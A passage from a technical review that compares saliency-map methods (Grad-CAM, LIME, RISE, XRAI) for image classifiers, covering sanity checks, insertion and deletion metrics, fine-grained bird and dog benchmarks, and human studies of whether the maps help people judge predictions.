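They also tested for coarseness more directly, by pasting objects into unrelated scenes and training one network to classify the object and another to classify the scene. A good map should put a larger share of its weight on the object for the first network than for the second. For Grad-CAM, this difference was 0.205 on ResNet-50, the lowest of five methods, and 0.693 on VGG-16, the second best. VGG-16's last grid is 14 by 14, while ResNet-50's is 7 by 7. Other differences between the networks could also matter, but the maps on ResNet-50 visibly spill past the objects, which supports the link to grid size.

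Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, avoided both blank patches and artificial shapes by putting four photographs in a two-by-two mosaic, two from the class that the map should explain and two from other classes. Precision is the share of the map's positive values that falls on the two photographs from that class, and a random map gets about 0.5. The study covered Grad-CAM and LIME but not RISE or XRAI.

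For ResNet-50, the ranking of the methods was fairly consistent across mosaics. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, was 0.88 for mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 for ImageNet as a whole. For VGG-11, alpha stayed below 0.6. Precision fell when the mosaics paired two similar breeds of mountain dog. For methods that also gave negative values, the researchers could compute further scores such as specificity. These usually produced different rankings, and no method did well on all of them.

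The mosaics barely penalize coarse maps. Each photograph measures 224 by 224 pixels, so a highlight can cover an entire bird without leaving the correct quarter. Fresz and colleagues also note that a map with a single bright pixel could get a perfect score without being useful. In the wing-mark example, a map highlighting the mark and a map highlighting the breast would both have a precision of 1.

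These studies don't settle which of the four methods is best. RISE leads on insertion and deletion, but only narrowly over Grad-CAM in Li and colleagues' tests, and it trails badly when the correct region is compact. The scores measure different properties, so the choice of method should start from what the user needs the map to do. Compactness matters more when the map must locate a small mark than when it must locate a goldfish.

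### Randomisation tests

A map can look convincing and still have little to do with the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the new maps with the original. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it couldn't learn what the classes look like. If the map hardly changes in either case, it can't be explaining what the network has learned.

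Of the four methods, they tested only Grad-CAM, which passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, which is another reason to distrust the stripes highlighted on the tiger cat. Li and colleagues found a related fault in guided backpropagation with a simpler check. They measured the correlation between the maps for a network's most and least likely classes, which was 0.99 for guided backpropagation, 0.01 for Grad-CAM and −0.24 for RISE. Guided backpropagation still had the best distances in Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' test. That test measured whether the map fell on the right shapes, which a map can do without depending on the class.

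Li and colleagues' check is also easy to pass because it compares the most and least likely classes. These might be a robin and a fire engine, whose evidence barely overlaps. Comparing the two most likely species would be a harder and more useful test.

The evidence that XRAI's maps depend on the network is indirect. Adebayo and colleagues had found that integrated gradients didn't convincingly pass when people compared its maps by eye. Kapishnikov and colleagues repeated a visual check on images of digits, using black and white baselines. The network trained on correct labels gave maps that highlighted the digits, while the one trained on random labels gave maps that looked random. Kapishnikov and colleagues argue that XRAI must depend on the network too, because it works from the pixel values that integrated gradients produces.

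XRAI uses the network's attributions to rank its segments, but the segments come from the photograph. Even with random attribution scores for the pixels, XRAI would produce a map with borders along a bird's wing and beak. The same is true of LIME when its superpixels follow visible edges. A person comparing maps by eye could easily mistake these outlines for something the network had learned, so a randomisation test of either method should compare the ranking of the segments and ignore their shapes.

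## Results on fine-grained datasets

Comparisons on closely related classes are less complete than those on everyday photographs. *Less Is More* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) evaluates Grad-CAM, LIME and RISE on the CUB birds. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on dividing saliency maps into separate local contributions, compare Grad-CAM with RISE on birds and dogs. *COSE* (Daroya, Sun and Maji, 2023) includes Grad-CAM and LIME. Of the four methods, *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (Shu, 2026) includes only Grad-CAM.

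| Study | Fine-grained data | Grad-CAM | LIME | RISE | XRAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | CUB | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | CUB, Stanford Dogs | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Daroya and colleagues | CUB, Oxford 102 Flowers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Shu | CUB, Oxford-IIIT Pet | Yes | No | No | No |

None of these studies covers XRAI, so its ability to separate similar species has to be judged from its algorithm and its results on other images.

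### Three methods on the CUB birds

Chen and colleagues explained a ResNet-101's predictions for 600 correctly classified CUB photographs, three per species. They ran the same test on two face datasets, Celeb-A and VGG-Face2, in which each class is one person. Lower deletion and higher insertion scores are better.

| Method | CUB deletion | CUB insertion | Celeb-A deletion | Celeb-A insertion | VGG-Face2 deletion | VGG-Face2 insertion |
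|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.0810 | 0.7224 | 0.2865 | 0.3721 | 0.3103 | 0.4733 |
| LIME | 0.1070 | 0.6812 | 0.1484 | 0.5246 | 0.2034 | 0.6185 |
| RISE | 0.0665 | 0.7193 | 0.1444 | 0.5703 | 0.1375 | 0.6530 |

On the bird photographs, RISE had the best deletion score, Grad-CAM and RISE were nearly tied on insertion, and LIME came last on both. The table doesn't show how much scores vary between images. If insertion scores vary about as much as they did in the ImageNet survey by Bodria and colleagues, an average over 600 photographs has a random error of about 0.01. Grad-CAM's insertion lead of 0.003 over RISE would then be too small to distinguish from chance, while its lead of 0.041 over LIME is probably real.

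Grad-CAM outperforms LIME here, the reverse of their order on ImageNet. In the original RISE experiments on ResNet-50, LIME beat Grad-CAM by 0.0015 on deletion and 0.017 on insertion. The similarity between species might explain the reversal, since LIME can miss a small mark among its superpixels or in photographs where half the bird is hidden.

The face results make it hard to accept that similarity between classes is enough to explain why LIME did worse than Grad-CAM elsewhere. Different people's faces are also similar, yet LIME easily beat Grad-CAM on both face datasets, with about half Grad-CAM's deletion score on Celeb-A.

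The experiments differ in several other ways that could change the order. In the RISE experiments, the methods explained the most probable class even when it was wrong, while Chen and colleagues kept only correctly classified birds. They also used a different network and a software library called Xplique. Their implementation details omit LIME's segmentation method and the number of altered copies it used. In the document experiments described earlier, changing the segmentation alone moved LIME's insertion score by far more than 0.04, so a difference in LIME's settings could easily explain this gap.

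### Steps larger than the mark

The size of each deletion step limits how much detail these scores can measure. The method Chen and colleagues propose divides a bird photograph into 25 regions, each covering 4% of the image, and adds or removes one region at a time. They don't state the step size for the ordinary Grad-CAM, LIME and RISE maps.

If those maps were also evaluated in 4% steps, the first step would remove about 2,000 pixels, nearly eight times the area of the wing mark. The scores would then measure how well each method ranks patches of roughly 45 by 45 pixels, but not how well it ranks the pixels within them.

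Zhang and colleagues used finer steps of 1.8%, or about 900 pixels. That is still three and a half times the area of the mark and close to the area of one cell in ResNet-50's 7 by 7 grid. Neither study can show whether a method isolates a detail as small as the mark.

### When finer regions score worse

The method in *Less Is More* gives a useful check on whether smaller regions help. It starts with an existing saliency map and divides the photograph into a 10 by 10 grid of patches. It sorts the patches by their importance in the map and groups them in fours, which gives the 25 regions. A greedy search then builds up a selection, adding whichever region most improves a total of four scores:

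- A confidence score from a network trained to estimate its own uncertainty.
- An effectiveness score that discourages regions with similar features.
- A consistency score that compares the features of the selected regions with the classifier's weights for the species.
- A collaboration score that rises when the rest of the photograph, without the selection, looks less like the species to the classifier.

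The search improved the insertion and deletion scores for all three maps. LIME's insertion score rose from 0.681 to 0.699, but Grad-CAM's hardly changed, from 0.7224 to 0.7231. We should expect some improvement because two of the four scores, consistency and collaboration, resemble these tests. Consistency measures what the selected regions contribute when visible, much as insertion does, and collaboration measures the effect of removing them, as deletion does.

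Chen and colleagues ran the search with each score alone, starting from a map made with HSIC-Attribution, the RISE-like method that measures statistical dependence. The search mostly improved the test that its score resembled, which was insertion for consistency and deletion for collaboration. Consistency alone gave an insertion score of 0.691 and a deletion score of 0.102. Collaboration alone gave a much worse insertion score, 0.541, but a better deletion score, 0.077.

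They also ran the full search without any starting map, treating each patch as a separate region:

| Grid | Patch width | CUB deletion | CUB insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 32 pixels | 0.106 | 0.690 |
| 10 by 10 | 22 pixels | 0.102 | 0.616 |
| 14 by 14 | 16 pixels | 0.085 | 0.581 |

Smaller patches improved deletion and worsened insertion. The patches in the last row are exactly the size of the wing mark, so this grid could isolate the mark if the two lined up. But it had the worst insertion score, probably because the classifier can't recognise a bird from a few scattered 16-pixel squares, however well chosen. Smaller mask cells cause the same difficulty in RISE. The number of steps also changes with the grid, so patch size may not explain the whole difference.

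This makes the insertion metric a questionable guide for finding small discriminative features, since a method's score may fall just as its regions become fine enough to be useful.

The greedy search's theoretical guarantee also depends on how the evidence is distributed. If the total score is submodular, meaning that each region adds less as the selection grows, the search reaches at least 63% of the best possible total. Chen and colleagues prove submodularity using approximations that assume each region is small and contributes to the explanation. A wing mark split between two regions could violate submodularity, because if the classifier needs both halves, the first adds almost nothing and the second adds a lot.

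### Misclassified birds

Chen and colleagues also ran a test on 400 CUB photographs that the ResNet-101 had misclassified. Starting from a black image, they restored regions in order of importance for the correct species and recorded the highest probability the model gave that species. The test included Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, but none of the four methods in this report.

When regions were ordered by Grad-CAM++, the probability of the correct species peaked at an average of 0.265. The greedy search over a 10 by 10 grid reached 0.524. So in many of these photographs, some combination of patches supports the right answer much more strongly than the combinations produced by the Grad-CAM++ ordering. This is consistent with the difficulty posed by evidence that two species share.

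The size of the gap partly reflects how many combinations the search can try. A complete greedy search tests 325 combinations with 25 patches and 10,440 with 144. The average peak rose from 0.451 to 0.547 from the smaller grid to the larger. Some of the extra combinations may have worked by accident, since a black image with a few visible squares looks very different from a training photograph.

When the search could restore only a quarter of the photograph, the order reversed, with the coarse grid reaching 0.260 and the fine grid 0.167. The fine grid's smaller patches were better at leaving out misleading evidence, but more of the bird had to be visible before the classifier responded.

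### Grad-CAM and RISE on birds and dogs

Zhang and colleagues scored their maps on 500 images. For deletion, they replaced the pixels with a heavily blurred copy instead of black. The table shows their results, converted from percentages, next to those from *Less Is More*.

| Data and network | Grad-CAM insertion | RISE insertion | Grad-CAM deletion | RISE deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, ResNet-101 (Chen and colleagues) | 0.722 | 0.719 | 0.081 | 0.067 |
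| CUB, ResNet-50 (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.364 | 0.355 | 0.186 | 0.173 |
| Stanford Dogs, ResNet-50 (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.351 | 0.326 | 0.163 | 0.151 |
| Stanford Dogs, VGG-16 (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.333 | 0.326 | 0.151 | 0.143 |
| CUB, VGG-16 (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.249 | 0.291 | 0.120 | 0.156 |

In the first four rows, Grad-CAM is slightly ahead on insertion and RISE on deletion. Both results reverse for VGG-16 on CUB, where the gaps are largest. In the original RISE paper, RISE led Grad-CAM on both scores on ImageNet, so RISE's insertion advantage seems to shrink or disappear on these datasets.

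One possible cause is that RISE gets less information from each mask when the classes are similar. A half-hidden goldfish may still be recognizable, but a half-hidden bird could belong to any of several species. If the classifier gives species A a low probability under most masks, the few that happen to give it a high probability determine much of the map. Neither study tests this explanation, and most of the insertion gaps are small enough for chance to matter.

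The samples may be small because RISE is slow. Zhang and colleagues measured 16.9 seconds per RISE explanation on their graphics card. At that speed, explaining one network's predictions on all 5,794 CUB test images would take about 27 hours.

The exact figures should also be read with some caution. Zhang and colleagues give their own method a CUB deletion score of 10.27% in the main comparison and 9.27% in a later table, apparently for the same setting. Their method is ahead of Grad-CAM and RISE with either score, but a similar error in a closer comparison, such as the 0.8-point deletion gap for VGG-16 on dogs, could change which method scores better.

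### A score for compact maps

Because insertion and deletion barely register the size of a highlight, Zhang and colleagues added a compact activation score:

$$\xi = C \times \frac{P_T}{P_A}$$

$P_T$ is the number of cells in the feature map, and $P_A$ is the number of cells with a value above zero in the explanation. $C$ is the share of the class activation in those cells. A high score therefore requires a small region that carries much of the activation.

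RISE scored between 5.66 and 6.02 across the four combinations of dataset and network, and Grad-CAM between 4.58 and 5.11. If $C$ is at most 1, Grad-CAM's score of 4.58 for ResNet-50 on CUB implies that no more than about 22% of the map was active, or 11 of 49 cells. RISE's score of 6.02 implies that at most eight cells were active.

RISE's lead is odd, because Li and colleagues had found its maps much less compact than Grad-CAM's on everyday scenes. Ordinary RISE maps also have values above zero almost everywhere, so without a threshold $P_T/P_A$ would be close to 1 and RISE couldn't reach 6. Zhang and colleagues must have removed the low values, but their definition doesn't include a threshold, and the ranking could depend on the one they used.

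Compactness also does not measure position. Two small maps with the same share of the activation get the same score, even if one is on the wing mark and the other is on a beak that both species share.

### One method and three sets of scores

Shu tested Grad-CAM on a ConvNeXt-Base, a newer convolutional network. With this result, three studies give insertion and deletion scores for Grad-CAM on the same 200 species:

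| Study | Network | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-101 | 0.722 | 0.081 |
| Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 0.364 | 0.186 |
| Zhang and colleagues | VGG-16 | 0.249 | 0.120 |
| Shu | ConvNeXt-Base | 0.563 | 0.489 |

The highest deletion score is six times the lowest. That spread is far larger than most differences between methods within a study.

As in the ImageNet tests, these differences may come from the classifiers more than from the maps. The choice of photographs also matters, because the starting probabilities are lower in a set that includes uncertain or wrong predictions than in one with only correct predictions.

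Shu's own method did much better on the same network, with an insertion score of 0.762 and a deletion score of 0.164. It sends a signal from each of the last feature maps back through the network to the pixels, rescaling it between stages so that the result looks like the input image. It then adds up these reconstructions, weighting each by the classifier's weight for the species. The map shows how strong the combined image is at each pixel.

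Grad-CAM's highlights were often in the wrong place. Their highest point fell on the bird in only 61.4% of the CUB photographs, and on the animal in only 37.9% of those from Oxford-IIIT Pet, a collection of cat and dog breeds. This is a more serious problem than the loss of fine detail when Grad-CAM's small grid is enlarged, which Shu blames for its poor deletion score. Lost detail can't be the main reason for that score, because deletion barely penalises a blurred highlight centred on the right place.

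Those figures are surprisingly low for a method that usually finds the object easily. A 7 by 7 grid is coarse, but it can still place a peak somewhere on a cat that fills much of the frame. The choice of layer or another detail of how Grad-CAM was adapted to ConvNeXt may have contributed. A comparison with an unusually weak version of Grad-CAM would exaggerate the new method's advantage.

### Whether the map changes with the answer

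Daroya and colleagues avoided blacked-out and blurred patches by altering photographs in ways used during the network's training, such as flipping them, rotating them or changing their contrast. They then compared the saliency maps before and after. The map should change if the predicted class changes, and otherwise stay the same apart from following any flip or rotation.

They measured the similarity of two maps with the structural similarity index, which compares their average brightness, their contrast and their pattern, and equals 1 for identical maps. Consistency is the average similarity when the prediction stays the same. Sensitivity is one minus the average similarity when it changes, either because of the alteration or because the comparison uses an earlier, partly trained version of the network. COSE, short for consistency-sensitivity, is the harmonic mean of the two:

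$$\mathrm{COSE} = \frac{2 \times \text{consistency} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{consistency} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

COSE is the harmonic mean of consistency and sensitivity, so it is low if either is low. If a method's maps have a similarity of 0.8 whether or not the prediction changes, its consistency is 0.8 and its sensitivity is 0.2, which gives a COSE of 0.32. A method that gives unrelated random maps would have high sensitivity but consistency close to zero.

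Grad-CAM had the best average of seven methods across five datasets, at 64.7%, while LIME averaged 60.1%. Two of the datasets, CUB and Oxford 102 Flowers, are fine-grained. The networks include two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T.

| Network | CUB, Grad-CAM | CUB, LIME | Flowers, Grad-CAM | Flowers, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 44.0% | 55.5% | 61.9% | 58.3% |
| ConvNeXt | 60.6% | 56.9% | 62.8% | 57.2% |
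| Swin-T | 62.5% | 59.1% | 67.4% | 62.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 64.8% | 58.3% | 68.3% | 61.4% |

Daroya and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM struggles on CUB because it highlights large areas, so its maps can differ only slightly. In the wing-mark example, if a change in contrast hides the mark, the classifier may switch from species A to species B while both Grad-CAM maps still cover the shared body.

However, Grad-CAM beat all six other methods on flowers with every network, so the table doesn't support a general weakness on fine-grained data. Its average on CUB is low mainly because of ResNet-50, and it beat LIME with the other three networks. Grid size can't easily explain the ResNet-50 result, because ConvNeXt also ends in a 7 by 7 grid at the usual input size. The ResNet-50 maps were unusually unresponsive on these birds, and the overall scores don't show why.

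A low sensitivity score doesn't prove that a map is unfaithful, since accurate maps of two similar species' scores can look alike. COSE penalises such maps, which is appropriate when the user wants to know what separates the species. But the maps may fail to show this because each explains only one class score.

Consistency scores favor smooth maps because shifting a broad bump by a few pixels hardly changes its similarity to the original, while the same shift can completely misalign the dots of a grainy map. LIME's randomly altered copies of the image, and possibly its superpixels, also change from run to run. Its lower scores may therefore come partly from sampling noise rather than from a failure to follow the classifier.

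The study also gives a little indirect evidence about XRAI. Integrated gradients, which supplies XRAI's pixel values, had an average COSE of 61.4% on CUB, compared with 58.0% for Grad-CAM and 57.4% for LIME. However, the integrated gradients maps used only a black baseline, and XRAI's grouping of pixels into segments could make its maps either more stable or less responsive.

### Covering the bird and finding the part

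Most localisation scores on bird photographs compare the map with the whole bird. Intersection over union, for example, is another name for the Jaccard coefficient, here measuring the overlap between the highlight and the bird. The table applies several scores to three possible highlights in the wing-mark example, where the bird fills a third of the frame and each highlight is uniform:

| Highlight | Peak on the bird | Share of the map on the bird | Intersection over union with the bird | Share of the map on the mark |
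|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mark alone | Yes | 100% | 1.5% | 100% |
| A 64 by 64 pixel patch of wing around the mark | Yes | 100% | 24.5% | 6.3% |
| The whole bird | Yes | 100% | 100% | 1.5% |

The first two scores don't distinguish between the highlights. Intersection over union ranks them in the wrong order for someone who wants to find the deciding detail. Only the score in the last column ranks the exact map highest, and it can be computed only if someone has marked the detail.

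Shu's results on CUB show how much the choice of explanation method matters. The comparison includes Score-CAM, which is related to Grad-CAM but weights feature maps by testing their effect on the output.

| Method | Intersection over union | Peak on the bird |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.401 | 0.614 |
| Score-CAM | 0.576 | 0.544 |
| Shu's method | 0.319 | 0.888 |

The method with the most peaks on the bird had the lowest overlap with its outline, and the method with the fewest peaks on the bird had the highest. Shu argues that low overlap is a sign of faithfulness, because the classifier relies on small regions and a good map should concentrate on them. This is plausible, especially since the same maps did well on insertion and deletion. But a small highlight on an irrelevant part of the bird would also have low overlap, so the localisation scores alone can't support the argument.

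### Tests against marked parts

Part annotations can catch that kind of error only if the test specifies which part should matter, as the attribute tests in the CALM and SCOUT papers do.

Zhang and colleagues used the part marks to check whether their explanations had become more selective. They examined 50 explanations with and without their saliency-partition module, which weakens the features around one cell at a time and records how much the prediction falls. With the module, the highlighted regions covered fewer pixels and fewer marked parts, and each pixel contributed more to the prediction.

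An explanation that highlights fewer parts is more specific, but not necessarily correct. Highlighting one irrelevant part would count as an improvement over highlighting three parts that included the right one. Zhang and colleagues also excluded explanations that contained none of the bird's annotated parts.

A part-based test is more convincing when there is separate evidence that the classifier uses the part. Shu gathered such evidence for the tail of the Birman, a cat breed. Shu outlined the tail in one photograph, ranked the network's channels by how much of each channel's reconstructed image fell inside the outline, then switched channels off and measured the probability of "Birman" on other photographs.

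| Channels switched off first | Probability of Birman with 70% off |
|---|---|
| Most concentrated on the tail | 0.61 |
| Random order | 0.83 |
| Least concentrated on the tail | 0.88 |

The tail-related channels clearly mattered more than the others. It is less clear that the tail itself did, because a channel that responds to the tail may also respond to similar fur elsewhere, and 70% of the channels is most of the layer. The experiment also covers only one region of one breed. Still, before a saliency map is penalized for highlighting something other than a bird's wing, the same procedure could help establish whether the classifier uses the wing.

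FunnyBirds, a 2023 dataset of computer-generated birds, allows a more direct check. It builds each species from parts such as a beak, wings and a tail, and software can render the same bird with a part missing. The resulting change in the classifier's output shows how much it relied on that part, and researchers can compare this with the importance the map gives the part. In the wing-mark example, this would mean rendering species A without its mark, leaving natural plumage instead of a grey or blurred patch. However, this check covers only classifiers of these artificial birds, and a map that correctly picks the wing over the beak could still miss a small mark on the wing.

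## Whether the maps help people tell similar classes apart

The tests described so far compare a map with a classifier's behaviour or with parts that people have marked, but they don't measure whether seeing the map helps people make better judgements. Researchers have tested this by giving people tasks such as spotting a wrong label or predicting what a classifier will do. Most of the experiments below used Grad-CAM and two used LIME, but none measured what people could do with RISE or XRAI maps.

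### Early trials

Selvaraju and colleagues tested Guided Grad-CAM, the version with added pixel detail, on photographs containing two kinds of everyday object. They showed 43 crowd workers a map for one of the two and asked which object it depicted. The workers were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided backpropagation alone. Guessing would give about 50%, so workers often chose the wrong object even with the better maps, although the objects were fairly easy to tell apart.

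The LIME study used a harder pair of animals, wolves and huskies, but a deliberately flawed classifier. The classifier had learned from 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Twenty-seven graduate students saw ten of its predictions, first without LIME's maps and then with them. After seeing the maps, 25 students suggested that the classifier might be using snow, up from 12, and three trusted it, down from ten. Some of this change may come from seeing the same pictures twice, because no comparison group saw them twice without the maps.

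### Judging a dog's breed

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, asked 320 people to accept or reject a ResNet-34's labels. Half of them worked on ImageNet and half on Stanford Dogs. Everyone saw the photograph, the label, the classifier's confidence and three training photographs of the predicted class. Some groups also saw one kind of explanation:

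| What people saw besides the confidence score | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation, another saliency method | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| A map of the most eye-catching object, made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| The three most similar training photographs of the predicted class | 76.1% | 57.2% |

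Grad-CAM made no significant difference on either dataset. On the dog dataset, people did significantly worse with extremal perturbation and with the similar photographs. People did as well with the map of the eye-catching object as with Grad-CAM, and that map is a useful control because it contains no information about the classifier.

These averages come from an unusual mix of images. A third had correct labels, a third had wrong labels from ordinary classifier mistakes, and a third were adversarial, meaning the researchers had altered them slightly to fool the classifier. So someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, and no group of participants did that well on the dogs.

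Nguyen and colleagues also reweighted the results for unaltered photographs to match how often each kind occurs in the dataset. On the dogs, a simple rule that accepted any label with a confidence of at least 50% was right 81.1% of the time. People who saw heat maps did worse than this rule, and the abstract describes this as the maps hurting performance compared with AI alone. But people who saw only the confidence score also did worse, so the maps can't be the whole cause. Participants probably did worse mainly because most of them knew little about dog breeds.

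On ImageNet, by contrast, reweighted accuracy rose from 84.8% with the confidence score alone to as much as 88.8% with a heat map. Nguyen and colleagues point out that about half of ImageNet's classes are man-made things, many familiar to everyone.

### Choosing between maps of birds

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested Grad-CAM on CUB birds with 50 crowd workers per experiment. They hid the species names so that people had to rely on the maps. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its map and judged whether the prediction was correct. They believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones.

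That gap is too small to be of much use. If a classifier is right 80% of the time and a viewer believes its predictions at these rates, the predictions the viewer believes would be right 81% of the time, and those the viewer rejects 77% of the time. The gap could also be due to chance, because there were only 50 participants and their results varied widely.

In the other main task, participants saw four maps of the same photograph, each for a different species, and chose the one for the correct species. They also said which species they thought the classifier had predicted. Random guessing would give 25% accuracy on each question.

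| Classifier's prediction | Chose the correct species | Chose the classifier's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 71.2% | 69.2% |
| Wrong | 26.4% | 53.6% |

When the classifier was right, people did far better than chance, and better than the 51.2% they scored on ImageNet. So Grad-CAM maps for different bird species look different enough for people to choose between them. When the classifier was wrong, people could often still tell which species it had picked, but they found the correct species no more often than by guessing. They seem to have learned more from the maps about the classifier's choice than about the bird's species. Participants also didn't need to know what separates the species, since they could choose the map that looked tidiest.

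*HIVE* has no group without maps, because the species names were hidden and such a group would have had no basis for answering. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) raises another criticism, arguing that people's ratings of vague concepts are unreliable. That paper is mainly about a different family of methods, and the objection applies less to a choice between four maps.

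### Learning to predict the classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested what people learn from maps. Participants studied five photographs with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs without maps. They did this three times. Some groups saw maps with the study photographs, while a baseline group did not. Each group had about 30 people.

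The researchers used three pairs of classes. The first repeated the husky and wolf test, with a classifier that relied on the background. The second was a pair of plant families whose leaves people can't easily tell apart by shape, and the third was kit foxes and red foxes. In both animal tests, half of the classifier's answers were wrong, so knowing the animals was no help in predicting them. The table shows accuracy after the last study session for Grad-CAM and for integrated gradients, which supplies XRAI's pixel values:

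| Class pair | No map | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky and wolf | 62.9% | 84.1% | 73.2% |
| Leaves | 78.6% | 82.4% | 85.3% |
| Kit fox and red fox | 58.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% |

Over all three sessions, Grad-CAM gave a significant benefit only for huskies and wolves, where it was the best of six methods. Integrated gradients gave a significant benefit only for leaves. Leaf veins and edges are fine details, so a pixel-level map may suit them better than Grad-CAM's coarse grid. The two methods' results on leaves are close, though, and the difference may be due to chance. No method helped with the foxes.

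### Grad-CAM and LIME side by side

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared Grad-CAM, LIME and guided backpropagation. The 166 participants (168 according to the methods section) were mostly graduates in information technology, and each saw only one kind of map. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants studied three photographs with maps. They then estimated how often a ResNet-50 classified that class correctly and predicted which of six more photographs it would get right.

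| Map | Average error in estimated accuracy | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 percentage points | 37% |
| Guided backpropagation | 20.3 percentage points | 39% |
| LIME | 21.3 percentage points | 40% |

In Kares and colleagues' experiment, Grad-CAM was significantly better than LIME on both tasks, but the differences were small. The display may explain some of the difference, because the original photograph was clearly visible behind the Grad-CAM maps and only faint behind LIME's. Kares and colleagues reduced this problem by also showing the original above each map. The experiment had no group without maps, so we can't tell whether any of the three methods helped. It also didn't use a fine-grained dataset. Trust and satisfaction were about the same in all three groups, so people's opinions of the maps couldn't be used to tell which worked best.

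### Why a map may not help

Colin and colleagues argue that maps show where a classifier found its evidence but not what the evidence was. This matters less for a husky in the snow, where the location is almost enough to identify the evidence. A viewer comparing two similar foxes may look at the right place and still not know which feature distinguishes them.

To test this idea, they automatically measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The more similar the regions were, the less the maps helped. The correlation was strong and the explanation is plausible, but the test included only three pairs of classes, which is too few to establish it. The pairs also differed in other ways. For example, the husky classifier used the background, while the fox classifier was an ordinary ImageNet network.

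A viewer also needs to know what the similar class looks like. Suppose a classifier labels a bird of species B as species A, and the map highlights the breast, which looks the same in both species. Someone who has never heard of B will see nothing wrong. A contrastive map might not highlight the breast, but the viewer would still have to know that A should have a mark on its wing.

Nguyen and colleagues' study shows how hard it is to help people learn the differences between similar breeds. One group saw photographs of the predicted breed that resembled the image being classified. On unaltered dog images, this group reached a reweighted accuracy of 82.9% and was the only one to beat the confidence rule. On adversarial images, the photographs often showed a breed almost identical to the true one, and people tended to accept the wrong label. They saw photographs of only the predicted breed,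 so nothing showed them how the true breed differed from it.

A map that covers the whole bird adds little even when the label is correct, because it confirms only that the classifier responded to the bird and not the sky, which most viewers would have assumed. If the label is wrong, such a map can make the error more convincing. Nguyen and colleagues observed this with adversarial images of dogs, where heat maps often highlighted a broad area of the body and people tended to agree with the classifier's mistake.

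These reasons may apply less to experts. A birdwatcher who knows the field marks of both species could check a highlighted wing for the right feature. Kim and colleagues suggest bird experts as better participants for this kind of study. Nguyen and colleagues tested 11 experts, but they were machine-learning researchers working on ImageNet. The five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%, and the six who used similar photographs averaged 76.7%. Understanding how heat maps work apparently didn't make them more useful than photographs, although groups this small give only a rough comparison.

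### Looking for background shortcuts

Maps may still be useful to developers, who can look through many of them for a repeated fault, such as a classifier that recognises seabirds by the water, instead of deciding whether one bird is species A or B. A coarse map is enough to show such a fault, and the developer doesn't need to know which species the bird could be confused with.

The husky and wolf results are the best evidence for this use, and the task somewhat resembles fine-grained classification because the two animals look fairly alike. Colin and colleagues' version included a comparison group, which the original LIME trial lacked, and Grad-CAM raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. However, the researchers introduced the fault themselves, and a background that predicts nearly every answer is easier to spot than a shortcut that affects one bird in 20.

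In a more realistic case, Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses using 250 pictures of each from an image search. It did well on held-out pictures from the same search, but was right only 82% of the time on a separate test. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses without changing the size of either class, and the retrained network scored 90%.

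This is a good example of a fault a map can expose, but it isn't a controlled test. The map showed only that the face mattered, and the link to gender came from looking at the mistakes. A developer who counted the men and women in the training pictures might have found the same problem without a map. Nguyen and colleagues also cite work by Adebayo and colleagues in which people who used maps to debug classifiers relied heavily on the predicted labels instead. Maps are therefore best used to suggest possible faults, which can then be tested, for example by moving the birds to new backgrounds.

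### Whether automatic scores predict the benefit

Four of these studies compared automatic scores with how people performed:

| Study | Automatic score | Relation to people's performance |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, Grad-CAM on ImageNet | Three localisation scores | Weak: correlations of 0.15 to 0.22 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, Grad-CAM on dogs | The same three | Negligible: between −0.12 and 0.07 |
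| Kim and colleagues, Grad-CAM | Three localisation scores | No meaningful relation |
| Colin and colleagues, six methods | Deletion | Weak, and possibly negative |
| Kares and colleagues, three methods | Seven scores of several kinds | Mixed |

Even the highest correlation, 0.22, accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues calculated these correlations from correctly classified photographs alone, so we can't tell from them whether better localisation helps people catch mistakes. We should expect a weak relation on the dogs, because a map can score well on localisation without showing what identifies the breed.

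Kares and colleagues found a similar mismatch between deletion scores and how well people did. Guided backpropagation had the best deletion score, 0.069, compared with 0.127 for Grad-CAM and 0.128 for LIME, yet people did best with Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM and LIME had almost the same deletion score, but people estimated the classifier's accuracy clearly better with Grad-CAM.

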